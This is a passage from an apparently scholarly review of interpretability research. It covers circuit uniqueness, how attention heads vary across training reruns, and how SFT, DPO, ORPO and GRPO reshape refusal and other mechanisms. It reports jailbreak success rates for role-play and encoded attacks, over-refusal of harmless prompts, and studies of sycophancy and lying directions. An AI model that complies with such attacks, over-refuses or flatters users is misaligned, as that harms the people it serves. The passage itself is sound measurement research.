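Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2's name-completion circuit, where earlier work had identified three main heads and eight backups. Removing the three main heads reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method's figure fell to 40 percent, so the result depended on which heads they removed, not just on the amount of damage. Freezing the heads the method selected at their normal outputs also sharply reduced the model's ability to recover. The method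 requires someone to identify the main heads first, and a poor choice will reveal the wrong backups or none.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to serve its purpose. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it lets researchers predict and control a network, even if other explanations exist, but that people who want to understand the network may need stricter criteria. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists pragmatic interpretability as one of six research orientations.

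How much uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to change a model's answer may need only one circuit that gives reliable control, even if others exist, although a successful edit doesn't by itself prove where the behavior is located. Making a behavior impossible requires finding every circuit that can produce it, including backups that are inactive in normal use.

Comparing two networks doesn't always require a unique circuit, as Sun and Toneva's test for a shared algorithm illustrates. Some differences are visible without any search for a circuit. For instance, the single-stage and two-stage sorting networks performed differently on long lists while intact, so neither self-repair nor the choice of circuit can explain that difference. The skeptical argument is strongest against studies that run one search on each network and compare the lists of components.

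## How much the location varies between runs of the same recipe

If a model trained with SFT and a model trained with preference optimization rely on different attention heads, the training method may be the reason, but two SFT runs might have differed just as much. To find out, researchers need to rerun each recipe and check whether the difference between methods exceeds the spread among reruns of the same method.

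### Matching heads across reruns

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 1,210 small language models to measure this spread for attention heads. They used 26 architectures, counting each choice of optimizer separately. Of these, 24 had two, four or eight layers, and they trained 50 copies of each that differed only in seed. The other two were 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small, with five copies each.

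Head numbers are arbitrary, so the researchers had to match heads by what they do. On any prompt, a head gives each token a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones. These weights form a table, and tables from two models are directly comparable because their rows and columns refer to the same tokens. The score for a head has four steps:

1. Run the head and one head from the same layer of a rerun on the same prompt, and compute the cosine similarity of their tables.
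2. Average this over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat for every head in that layer of the rerun, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best scores over all the other reruns.

On a prompt of three tokens, a head that always attends to the previous token has the rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), since the first token can attend only to itself. A head that makes every token attend to itself has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Only the first rows agree, so the similarity is 1/3. But if any head in that layer of the rerun is a previous-token head, the best score is 1.

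In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again toward the end. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually 40 to 80 percent of the way through. Pandey found the sycophancy and lying directions most alike in an overlapping range, so the two behaviors may share a direction in layers whose individual heads are hard to match between runs.

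Bali and colleagues then let each head match a head in any layer. Most of the best matches were still at the same depth, although heads in the middle layers matched heads in neighboring layers more often. A head's depth is therefore a reasonable first guess for where to find its counterpart in a rerun, but it is least reliable in the middle layers.

Several heads in one model can match the same head in another, which raises the score, so 0.70 doesn't mean that 70 percent of heads reappear. Good matches are easy to find in the early and late layers because heads there resemble other heads in the same layer. Heads in the middle layers are the most distinctive, which may explain some of the dip. The score also measures only where a head attends, not what it writes to the residual stream.

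Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, but part of that drop may come from how the score is calculated. The first token always attends to itself, so two heads that each pick out one token per row will always agree on the first row. If they agree on no other row, they score 1/5 on a 5-token prompt and 1/50 on a 50-token prompt.

Instability would matter less if the model didn't need the unstable heads, so Bali and colleagues switched off each head and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The correlations with stability were small and noisy, but switching off unstable heads tended to hurt prediction more in later layers than in earlier ones.

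### Weight decay and the residual stream

The recipe affects how much the heads vary between runs. Bali and colleagues trained half of their architectures with Adam, a standard optimizer, and half with AdamW, a version that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step (weight decay). AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks, and these models predicted text about as well as they did with Adam. It made little difference to head stability in the shallow models with MLP blocks.

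The researchers tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights, which help determine which tokens an attention head attends to, tended to be less stable. Among the eight-layer architectures, the correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.84. Since the 0.70 figure comes from a model trained with Adam, it probably overstates the variation in similar models trained with weight decay.

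The residual stream was more stable than the heads, but the two were scored with different measures on different scales, so the gap between the scores doesn't show how much more stable the stream is. Bali and colleagues compared streams with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. CKA ignores rotations, because rotating all of a network's activations leaves the distances between them unchanged. The result is therefore compatible with McCann's finding that separately trained models differ by what looks like a random rotation, and it doesn't show that a probe from one run will work on another.

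### The same timetable in different layers

The Pythia language models, which other researchers already use, allow a similar comparison because several sizes have nine released reruns each. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott followed previous-token heads through training in the reruns of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in nearly every run. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 percent of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the previous token. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between model sizes.

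Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same contrast in a less mechanical task: using a neighboring word to settle the meaning of an ambiguous one, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured a model's performance by how well its internal vectors for the ambiguous word predicted people's judgments of whether two uses were related.

In the main 14-million-parameter model, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly to the clarifying word. Disabling them reduced the model's performance by about 21 percentage points more than disabling other heads in that layer. In the nine reruns, performance and attention both changed abruptly between about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. But the head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in roughly half of the reruns and in layer 4 in most of the others.

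The one-layer shift is a real change in location, since this model has only six layers. Someone who edited layer 3 based on the main model would miss the most attentive head in about half of the reruns. However, Rivière and Trott disabled heads only in the main models. In the reruns they tracked attention, so the layer 4 heads may contribute less or do something else with the word they attend to. The smallest Pythia also does poorly at this task, explaining only 15 percent of the variation in human judgments.

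The location also varied in an isolated case from another task. The transformers in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) match opening and closing brackets, usually with specialized attention in layer 1. A model trained from one extra seed reached similar accuracy on distant brackets, but its specialized attention was in layer 0.

Two checkpoints from one run can differ as much in their leading heads as two separate runs, so a difference in training stage can be mistaken for an effect of the seed. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examined how Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. In the 1-billion-parameter model, two heads in layer 15 were responsible for almost all of this behavior early in training, but a head in layer 13 later took over. No model in the study had the same three leading heads at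 step 2,000 and step 143,000, and the leading heads often changed after the behavior had settled.

Cutoffs can also make runs look more different than they are. The head counts for the ten Pythia reruns in *The price of knowing how a network computes* depend on a cutoff of 90 percent: a set of heads counted as enough only if it succeeded on more than that share of the tests. In a small recurrent network from the same study, the smallest sufficient set shrank from four units to three between two checkpoints only because the best set of three had crossed the 90 percent line. Small samples make this problem worse. With 100 prompts, false claims near a cutoff passed 38 percent of the time under the usual estimates.

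### Behavior, dynamics and weights

Variation between runs doesn't rise or fall as a single quantity. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence by updating an internal state at each step. The four tasks were remembering recent inputs, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave, and tracking a position from a series of movements. Networks trained on a given task all reached a similar training error, and the researchers then measured three kinds of variation:

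- **Behavior:** how widely the networks' errors spread on longer trials than those in training.
- **Dynamics:** how different the rules are by which their internal states change over time, after the best rotation or reflection.
- **Weights:** how far apart the weights are after reordering the units to match as closely as possible.

| Change to the recipe | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behavior |
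|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Wider network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalty favoring simpler weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Feature learning is the extent to which training builds new internal features instead of relying on the network's random initial ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that fewer dynamics can solve a harder task, so networks trained on it converge on similar dynamics. But a harder task also requires more feature learning, because the random initial features are no longer enough. Each network therefore moves further from its own starting weights, and the final weights differ more between networks.

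Tigges and colleagues expected that harder tasks might produce more varied circuits in language models. This can be consistent with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose harder tasks mostly added requirements, such as more inputs to remember, while a harder language task may also allow more ways to succeed. Huang and colleagues did not examine tasks with several distinct kinds of solution.

The researchers found the effect of width while holding the strength of feature learning constant, but in ordinary training, wider networks tend to rely more on their random starting features, which can make their dynamics more varied.

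Some of the variation in weights probably still comes from labeling. These networks use tanh, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the sign of everything that enters and leaves a unit doesn't change the network's output. The comparison of weights still counts it as a difference. Even so, the table gives a reason not to infer one kind of variation from another, because a change in the recipe that makes two networks compute more alike can also move their weights further apart. Such a change would make it easier to explain both networks but harder to reuse a weight edit.

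### Fine-tuning compared with its own reruns

These networks all started from different random weights. Fine-tuning runs usually start from the same model, so we might expect them to end up much closer together. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B several times on function calling, in which a model writes a formatted request to another program.

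They summarized each model as a graph of features that tend to be active together. Using SAEs trained on the original model, they recorded which features were active in layers 14 and 22 on 500 passages of general text. They multiplied the activity of each layer 14 feature by that of each layer 22 feature, averaged the products over the passages, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs, which are the graph's edges. The distance between two graphs is

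D = 1 − (edges in both) / (edges in either).

If two graphs share 9,820 edges, then 10,180 edges appear in at least one of them, and D is 0.035. If they share 9,700, D is 0.058.

Two SFT runs that differed only in seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, while the SFT models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the original. Comparing one SFT model with the original would show about 300 replaced edges, but another run of the same recipe would differ from the first in more than 175 edges.

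The test is whether fine-tuning moves a model further from the original than reruns are from each other. Chen and colleagues also applied this test to DPO and to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the original | Runs beyond the rerun range |
|---|---|---|---|
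| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

SFT clearly passes. It also passed when the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, and under four other measures of distance. DPO is at the edge of its range. At 29 steps, between none and three of the four DPO runs fell outside that range, depending on which of the five measures was used.

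GRPO is inside its range, although it raised the model's accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems from 53 percent to about 89 percent. The GRPO runs varied in length and one had a different reward, which probably widened the range and made a change in location harder to detect.

A result inside the range does not show that training left the model's internals unchanged, because all the runs may share a change. Suppose training moves every model 2 units in one common direction and 3 units in a direction of its own, with all these directions perpendicular. Each model is then √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 units from the original, but any two are √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 units apart. This test would miss the shared change because each model is closer to the original than to the other models. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was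 none.

### How much of the rerun distance is real

After submitting their paper, Chen and colleagues discovered that the type of GPU also affected the graphs. When they rebuilt the original model's graph from the same weights on a newer type of GPU, it changed by 0.037, about as much as in a rerun. Tiny rounding differences probably caused the change by reordering edges near the 10,000-edge cutoff.

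The researchers first reported that 0, 2 and 4 of the DPO runs fell outside the range at 12, 29 and 60 steps, which looked like an effect that grew with training. When they built all the graphs on one type of GPU, the counts became 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim. The figures in the table come from the corrected graphs.

If rounding errors alone can move a graph by 0.037, as the GPU result suggests, reruns that are 0.035 apart may differ mainly in which weak edges pass the cutoff. The range of distances between reruns is still the right baseline for this measure, but it doesn't show that reruns differ from one another in substance by more than half as much as they differ from the original model.

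Other measures hardly vary between reruns. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B twice with SFT, changing both the seed and the sample of data. The two weight updates had sizes of 10.4 and 10.5 and scored 0.097 and 0.096 on a measure of how many directions an update is spread over. Two DPO runs agreed just as closely. But updates can have the same size and spread while changing different weights, so this agreement is weak evidence that the runs changed the same ones.

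### What a few reruns can establish

The distance from the original model to the first SFT model was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. This figure can't be converted into a probability in the usual way, because the six distances between reruns come from only four models and so are not independent.

Chen and colleagues calculated how strongly four reruns can support the claim that SFT changes the graph more than rerunning it does. Suppose the claim is false, so that the original model behaves like one more run and the five models are interchangeable. Call a model the odd one out if it is further from each of the others than any two of the others are from each other. At most one model can be the odd one out, because if A and B both were, then for any third model C, the distance from A to C would be both larger and smaller than the distance from B to C. Each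 of the five models is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability that it is the original is at most 1/5.

With k reruns, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1), however large the effect. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 takes 19 reruns, all outside the range. Chen and colleagues later did 20 reruns for SFT, and all were outside the range, which gives p ≤ 1/21. The calculation still depends on treating the original as one more run, even though every run started from it.

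Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, the four SFT models were 0.0571 to 0.0615 from the original and the four DPO models were 0.0317 to 0.0356 from it, so the ranges don't overlap. If the method made no difference, every way of dividing the eight distances into two groups of four would be equally likely. There are 8!/(4!·4!) = 70 ways, and only two separate the groups completely, one with all the SFT distances on top and one with all the DPO distances on top. The probability is therefore at most

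2·4!·4!/8! = 2/70 = 1/35,

or about 0.03. Chen and colleagues made this calculation after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. It also compares two complete recipes, and the SFT recipe used a learning rate ten times as high, along with different data. The result therefore can't be credited to the difference between imitation and preference training.

### Displacement without a changed mechanism

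A graph of features that are active together doesn't show which features cause the model's output. So Chen and colleagues ran a pre-planned causal test on 4,816 new prompts, in which they disrupted the layer 14 features whose edges were unique to the SFT graph. At the full 10,000 edges, this changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much on average as disrupting random features that were active equally often. The median ratio was only 3.5.

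The displaced features therefore matter to the output, but they might have mattered just as much before fine-tuning. If SFT had given them a new role, their importance relative to the features found only in the original graph should have been greater in the SFT model than in the original model. It was smaller in the SFT model for graphs of 5,000 and 10,000 edges. At 2,000 edges, the test failed a check the researchers had set for it.

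Chen and colleagues conclude that SFT reliably displaces the graph, but don't claim that it changes a mechanism. Their graphs come from general text instead of function-calling prompts. Repeating the comparison on function-calling prompts gave results too noisy to detect even the SFT change, so the study doesn't show where in the model the new skill is.

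## Whether the training method changes which components carry a behavior

A direct test is to teach one base model the same behavior by several methods and compare the components responsible. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) came closest to this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, a study of refusal. They used three methods to train Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests: SFT, SFT on answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO. Every run started from the base model and updated all the weights. Because the three versions of each model share their starting weights, head 25 in one version corresponds to head 25 in the others, which avoids the usual problem of arbitrary head numbers.

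### Patching the refusal circuit

Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They measured a model's leaning toward refusal as L, the score of its most probable refusal token minus the score of its most probable compliance token. They then patched activations from the harmless prompt into a run on the harmful one, one at a time, and computed

effect = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful).

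Suppose L is 4 on the harmful prompt and −6 on the harmless one. If patching a component lowers L to 1, the effect is (1 − 4)/(−6 − 4) = 0.3, so the component was promoting refusal. If patching raises L to 7.3, the effect is −0.33, so the component was suppressing refusal.

The search had three steps:

1. Patch the whole residual stream at each layer and keep the five layers with the largest effects.
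2. Estimate the effect of each attention head in those layers from gradients, which is fast but approximate.
3. Patch the MLP blocks in those layers and the five top-ranked heads, to measure their effects directly.

| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25 in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLP blocks |
| Gemma-2-9B | All tested components (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLPs in layer 39 (−0.44) and layer 37 (+0.25) | All tested components (+0.24 to +0.47) |
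| Qwen3-8B | MLP in layer 32 (promotes refusal) | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

Nguyen and colleagues describe the Llama results as a shift from attention heads to MLP blocks. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated under all three methods, and the strongest head under ORPO had an effect of only +0.19. Which components carry the behavior therefore depends on the starting model as well as the training method.

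In Llama, head 25 suppresses refusal and the layer-31 MLP promotes it, so the shift between them doesn't show a single function moving from a head to an MLP. Head 25 also suppressed refusal under the other two methods, at −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 with ORPO, so the training method changed the strength of the head's effect more than its location.

The search also covered different components in different versions. In Gemma, the five selected layers were 37 to 41 after SFT, but 27, 28, 37, 39 and 40 after SFT with reasoning. A component can therefore be missing from one list because nobody patched it. The first step also tends to select late layers, since a residual stream copied near the end of the network already contains most of the answer, so the search would miss a difference in how early layers recognize harm.

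### Whether the models learned the same refusal

Models trained with the three methods refused at very different rates. Nguyen and colleagues tested each model on 420 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that includes requests disguised as role play or written in code, and on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous.

| Model and measure | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
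| Llama: attacks that succeed | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama: harmless prompts refused | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma: attacks that succeed | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma: harmless prompts refused | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen: attacks that succeed | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen: harmless prompts refused | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

One Llama model complied with a third of the attacks and another with almost none, so they don't clearly share a behavior, and finding different components in them is weak evidence of multiple realization. Qwen's two SFT versions are the closest match, with similar attack success rates on StrongREJECT and on a second set of 2,000 attacks (35.3 and 36.6 percent). The top component was an MLP that promotes refusal in one version and an MLP that suppresses it in the other. However, the first version also refused more than twice as many harmless prompts, which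 could also explain the difference.

Another mismatch is that the Gemma and Qwen versions trained on reasoning wrote out an assessment of the request before answering, which the researchers had to remove to classify the answers. A model that has just written that a request is harmful can base its refusal on that text, which a model that answers immediately can't do. Llama often skipped the written reasoning on direct harmful requests, so this explanation fits it less well.

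The training data differed too. Both SFT versions used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 examples from the safety data. Three passes in batches of 128 give about 260 updates for ORPO, compared with about 470 for SFT. An apparent effect of ORPO could therefore come from training on fewer examples or on a larger share of safety data.

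SFT with reasoning used the same prompts and objective as plain SFT but different target answers. The study's most consistent result was that, in all three models, the refusal directions after plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, and not just the data, reshapes refusal. But changing the target answers separated the directions more than changing the objective did, which suggests that the data matter at least as much.

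### One run per condition

Nguyen and colleagues trained each condition once, all with the same seed, so the differences between methods can't be compared with the variation between reruns of a single method. They checked the component rankings by resampling the prompts 1,000 times. The rankings were fairly stable in Qwen, but in Gemma their average correlation with the original ranking was only 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO. Resampling measures how much the rankings depend on the choice of prompts, but not how much they would change with retraining. Results varied even when the same Gemma ORPO model was tested twice, as it refused 18 of the 256 harmless prompts in the first test but complied with them in the second.

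Using three base models provides a little replication. If the training method made no difference, each of a model's three versions would be equally likely to have the most unusual refusal direction. The probability that the same method would produce the most unusual direction in all three models would then be 3 × (1/3)³ = 1/9. The result is suggestive, but this probability is well above the usual significance threshold of 1/20.

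Steering individual heads did not confirm the patching results. When the researchers steered head 25 in the SFT version of Llama, the output collapsed into a repeated token. Their code disturbed some answers even with the steering strength set to zero. In the SFT version of Gemma, steering a single head barely changed the attack success rate, which they attribute to self-repair.

Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that reliance on attention heads makes the SFT versions of Llama and Gemma vulnerable to role play, while reliance on MLP blocks makes Qwen vulnerable to encoded requests, such as text with the vowels removed. But more than 70 percent of the encoded attacks already succeeded against Qwen's base model, so an inherited weakness explains Qwen's vulnerability at least as well as a newly trained circuit does. The study also used only 60 prompts for each kind of attack.

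### The same reward with different use of information

Matching performance removes one of these problems. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared training methods in small artificial worlds. In each world, a hidden process with two parts, a task variable and a nuisance variable, generates a sequence of tokens. To predict these tokens well, a network has to estimate the probabilities of both variables. These estimates are its belief state, and the researchers could calculate the correct estimates exactly.

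In the main experiment, the researchers then trained the network to name a token, with a reward that depended only on the task variable. If the possible answers are labeled A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2, the reward depends only on the letter, so A1 and A2 always earn the same reward. Which of the two the pretrained network outputs depends on the nuisance variable, and further training may or may not preserve that dependence.

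Li and colleagues measured what happened to the nuisance information in three ways:

- **R (represented):** how well a linear probe can recover the information from the activations.
- **U (used):** how much the network's choices change between two sequences that have the same task symbols but different nuisance symbols.
- **A (allocated):** the share of the variation in the activations that the information accounts for.

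Each measure is a ratio to its value in the pretrained network, so 1 means no change. If R falls, training has erased the information. If R stays high but U falls, the information is still there but no longer affects the decision, which Li and colleagues call rerouting. If only A falls, training has only scaled the signal down, and the rest of the network applies larger weights to it.

One of the methods was reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained network's output probabilities have moved from the original ones, and the network maximizes its expected reward minus β times this divergence. The best possible solution has a simple form:

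new probability ∝ old probability × exp(expected reward / β).

Suppose the original network gives A1, A2, B1 and B2 probabilities of 30, 10, 40 and 20 percent, the right letter is certainly A, and β is 1. The rule multiplies the probabilities of A1 and A2 by about 2.72, and rescaling all four to sum to 100 percent gives 48, 16, 24 and 12 percent. A1 is still three times as likely as A2. Equally rewarded answers keep their original ratio, so the network must keep using whatever determined that ratio.

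For SFT, the example answers came from a demonstrator that always named the same token for a given letter. A network that imitates it has no reason to consult the nuisance variable. The two methods reached almost the same reward:

| Measure | Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.691 | 0.693 |
| R for information that affects the next token | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| R for information that affects only later tokens | 1.00 | 0.75 |
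| U | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| A | 0.69 | 0.13 |

After SFT, most of the nuisance information was still decodable, but the network had largely stopped using it to choose an answer. During ordinary next-token prediction, the network still responded to the nuisance variable at 56 percent of the original strength. These results are averages over three seeds. SFT had the same effect in all 48 runs in other worlds and architectures, where U never exceeded 0.35.

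This is a cleaner case than refusal because the two networks earn equal reward, so a difference in skill can't explain why one of them ignores the nuisance variable. But they still choose differently between A1 and A2, which is what U measures, so their behavior matches only if we count naming the right letter and disregard the exact token. The experiment also doesn't compare individual heads or MLP blocks, so it shows that the networks use information differently but not where that difference arises.

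Li and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the original model or the demonstrator who wrote the examples chooses among equally good answers, not to imitation itself. If the demonstrator's choices followed the nuisance variable, continuing to use that variable would help an SFT network match the examples. Reinforcement learning without the KL penalty also reduced U, to between 0.53 and 0.67, as the networks settled on one token per letter. The labels "SFT" and "reinforcement learning" are therefore too coarse to identify the cause.

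A method could change how the network stored the information even when the network still used it. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.04, the directions that carried the nuisance information rotated by 20 to 77 degrees, and probes fitted to the original network failed. New probes recovered the information, so a researcher who used only the old ones would have wrongly concluded that training had erased it.

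These transformers had only four layers. Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using artificial sequences placed in the prompt. The KL penalty again restored the original model's ratios between equally rewarded answers. Without it, training exaggerated the models' original preferences instead of making them converge on one token. The researchers trained the Qwen3 models only with reinforcement learning, so the evidence for the contrast with SFT comes only from the small networks.

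### Features after SFT and reinforcement learning

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in ordinary language models in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT versions imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. The reinforcement learning versions used GRPO, with a reward for a correct final answer.

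To compare the results, the researchers used a sparse crosscoder, an SAE trained on several models at once. It learns one list of features for all the models, but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. A feature's score is the length of its direction in the trained model divided by the sum of its lengths in the trained and base models. Lengths of 4 and 1 give 0.8, so the feature belongs mostly to the trained model. A feature shared equally by both models scores about 0.5.

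Most features were shared under both methods, but SFT produced many more that scored above 0.8 than reinforcement learning did, along with some that existed almost entirely in the base model. The features most specific to the SFT version appeared early and mostly stayed. Under reinforcement learning, the top 50 changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until late in training. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

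These differences are hard to attribute to the objective alone, because SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high and only the SFT models had to copy another model's style of reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B scored similarly on a mathematics test after SFT (69.2 percent) and after reinforcement learning (71.4 percent). On a test of common sense, however, its score fell from 77.6 percent to 30.1 percent after SFT, but only to 76.1 percent after reinforcement learning. Some of the features that SFT added or removed may reflect this damage rather than how the model solves mathematics problems. The crosscoder also read only the middle layer, so the study can't show whether a skill moved to another depth.

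Shi and colleagues then looked for features that help the reinforcement learning models on subjects outside mathematics. They found 50 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in the larger one. Setting these features to zero made the models miss 14 to 46 percent of the questions that they had answered correctly and the base models had not. Amplifying the features in the base models fixed 12.5 to 56 percent of their errors on such questions.

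This is causal evidence, but the choice of questions exaggerates the effect. Any disturbance can only lower the score on questions a model already gets right and raise it on questions it gets wrong. Random guessing among four options would fix a quarter of the errors. Disturbing randomly chosen features by the same amount would show how much of the effect is specific to these features. Shi and colleagues also didn't report what happens when they remove these features from the SFT models, which is the test relevant to whether the two methods rely on different mechanisms.

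### Comparisons of attention heads

Two other studies compared the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning on individual attention heads. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each method to answer science questions, then searched for the relevant heads in each version. The SFT version kept 52 percent of the heads in the original circuit, and the reinforcement learning version kept 68 percent.

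These circuits are so large that much of their overlap could be chance. The original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads. The SFT circuit contained about 265, or 46 percent of all heads, so a random set of that size would include, on average, 46 percent of the original circuit. For the reinforcement learning circuit, the overlap expected by chance is 51 percent. The SFT circuit overlaps with the original only slightly more than a random set would. The reinforcement learning run also started from the SFT model, so the two versions are successive stages of one training route.

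Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics and searched for its circuit every 100 steps. SFT added many attention heads, mostly in the middle and late layers, and most of them stayed until the end. GRPO added fewer, which came and went as the reward fluctuated, and its final set overlapped little with the late-layer heads from SFT. Some of this turnover may come from the search, since repeated searches of a single network can return different circuits. But the same search found a stable set after SFT, so search noise probably doesn't explain all of the turnover.

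Park and colleagues didn't compare models that performed equally well, and their SFT models solved fewer problems after training than before. In Llama-3.2-1B, the new SFT heads were in the early and middle layers instead. Even if SFT reliably adds heads, it doesn't by itself determine which layers they appear in.

### The experiment still missing

None of these studies combines matched behavior, several seeds for each method, and a causal test of the components. A suitable starting point is the design Barez and colleagues describe, which branches several runs from one checkpoint, changes a single factor, and compares the resulting models. For refusal, some runs could use ORPO and others SFT on the same preference pairs, with SFT training only on the preferred responses and ORPO also using the rejected ones.

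The researchers would next have to choose checkpoints that refuse the same harmful prompts and answer the same harmless ones, because equal average refusal rates are not enough. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, a 2026 study of how late pretraining affects later training, six versions of a model had closely matched refusal rates after SFT with three seeds. Their refusal rates diverged when they were then trained with the same DPO recipe. The study measured only behavior, but it suggests that models with the same refusal rate can still differ in ways that affect what they learn next.

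Each method would also need at least four runs. Head 25's effects of −0.33 after SFT and −0.15 after ORPO would be weak evidence of a difference between the methods if SFT reruns ranged from −0.35 to −0.10. The evidence would be much stronger if every SFT run fell below −0.30 and every ORPO run stayed above −0.20.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran a causal test by transplanting attention patterns between trained models. They used two public model series, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and in each compared a DPO checkpoint with the reinforcement learning checkpoint trained from it. The reinforcement learning checkpoint was more easily swayed by a user's wrong suggestion. When they gave either checkpoint the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, its susceptibility moved 61 to 73 percent of the way to the other's level. Control swaps in random layers, chosen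 to exclude those already implicated, moved it less than 30 percent of the way.

Gupta and colleagues tested one pair of checkpoints in each series, and the second training method built on the first, so they didn't compare independent routes. Researchers could try the same kind of swap on the refusal models by copying the layer-31 MLP's output from a Llama model trained on reasoning into one trained by plain SFT, then measuring how much refusal changes. If the training method determines which components matter, the change should recur across seeds and be larger than the change from the same swap between two SFT reruns.

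## Whether fine-tuning builds new mechanisms or adjusts inherited ones

If fine-tunes of one checkpoint rely on the same attention heads, each may have inherited those heads from the checkpoint, so their agreement is weak evidence that networks with different starting weights would converge. Human arms and bat wings similarly contain the same bones because both come from the forelimb of a common ancestor, whereas the octopus and mammal eyes that Putnam mentioned evolved separately. The head that suppressed refusal in Llama under all three training methods may have been inherited in this way.

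To show independent convergence, researchers would have to pretrain several models from different seeds, fine-tune each one, and match their heads before comparing them. Comparing fine-tunes of one checkpoint is still useful for the narrower question of whether fine-tuning builds a mechanism or changes how the model uses one it already had.

### Different changes with the same result

When training makes a behavior rarer, the outputs alone don't show why. Wang, Yang and colleagues list several possibilities in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026). Training may have removed the mechanism, built a competing one, rotated the representation behind the behavior, kept the model out of the states that activate the mechanism, or weakened the mechanism's effect on the output.

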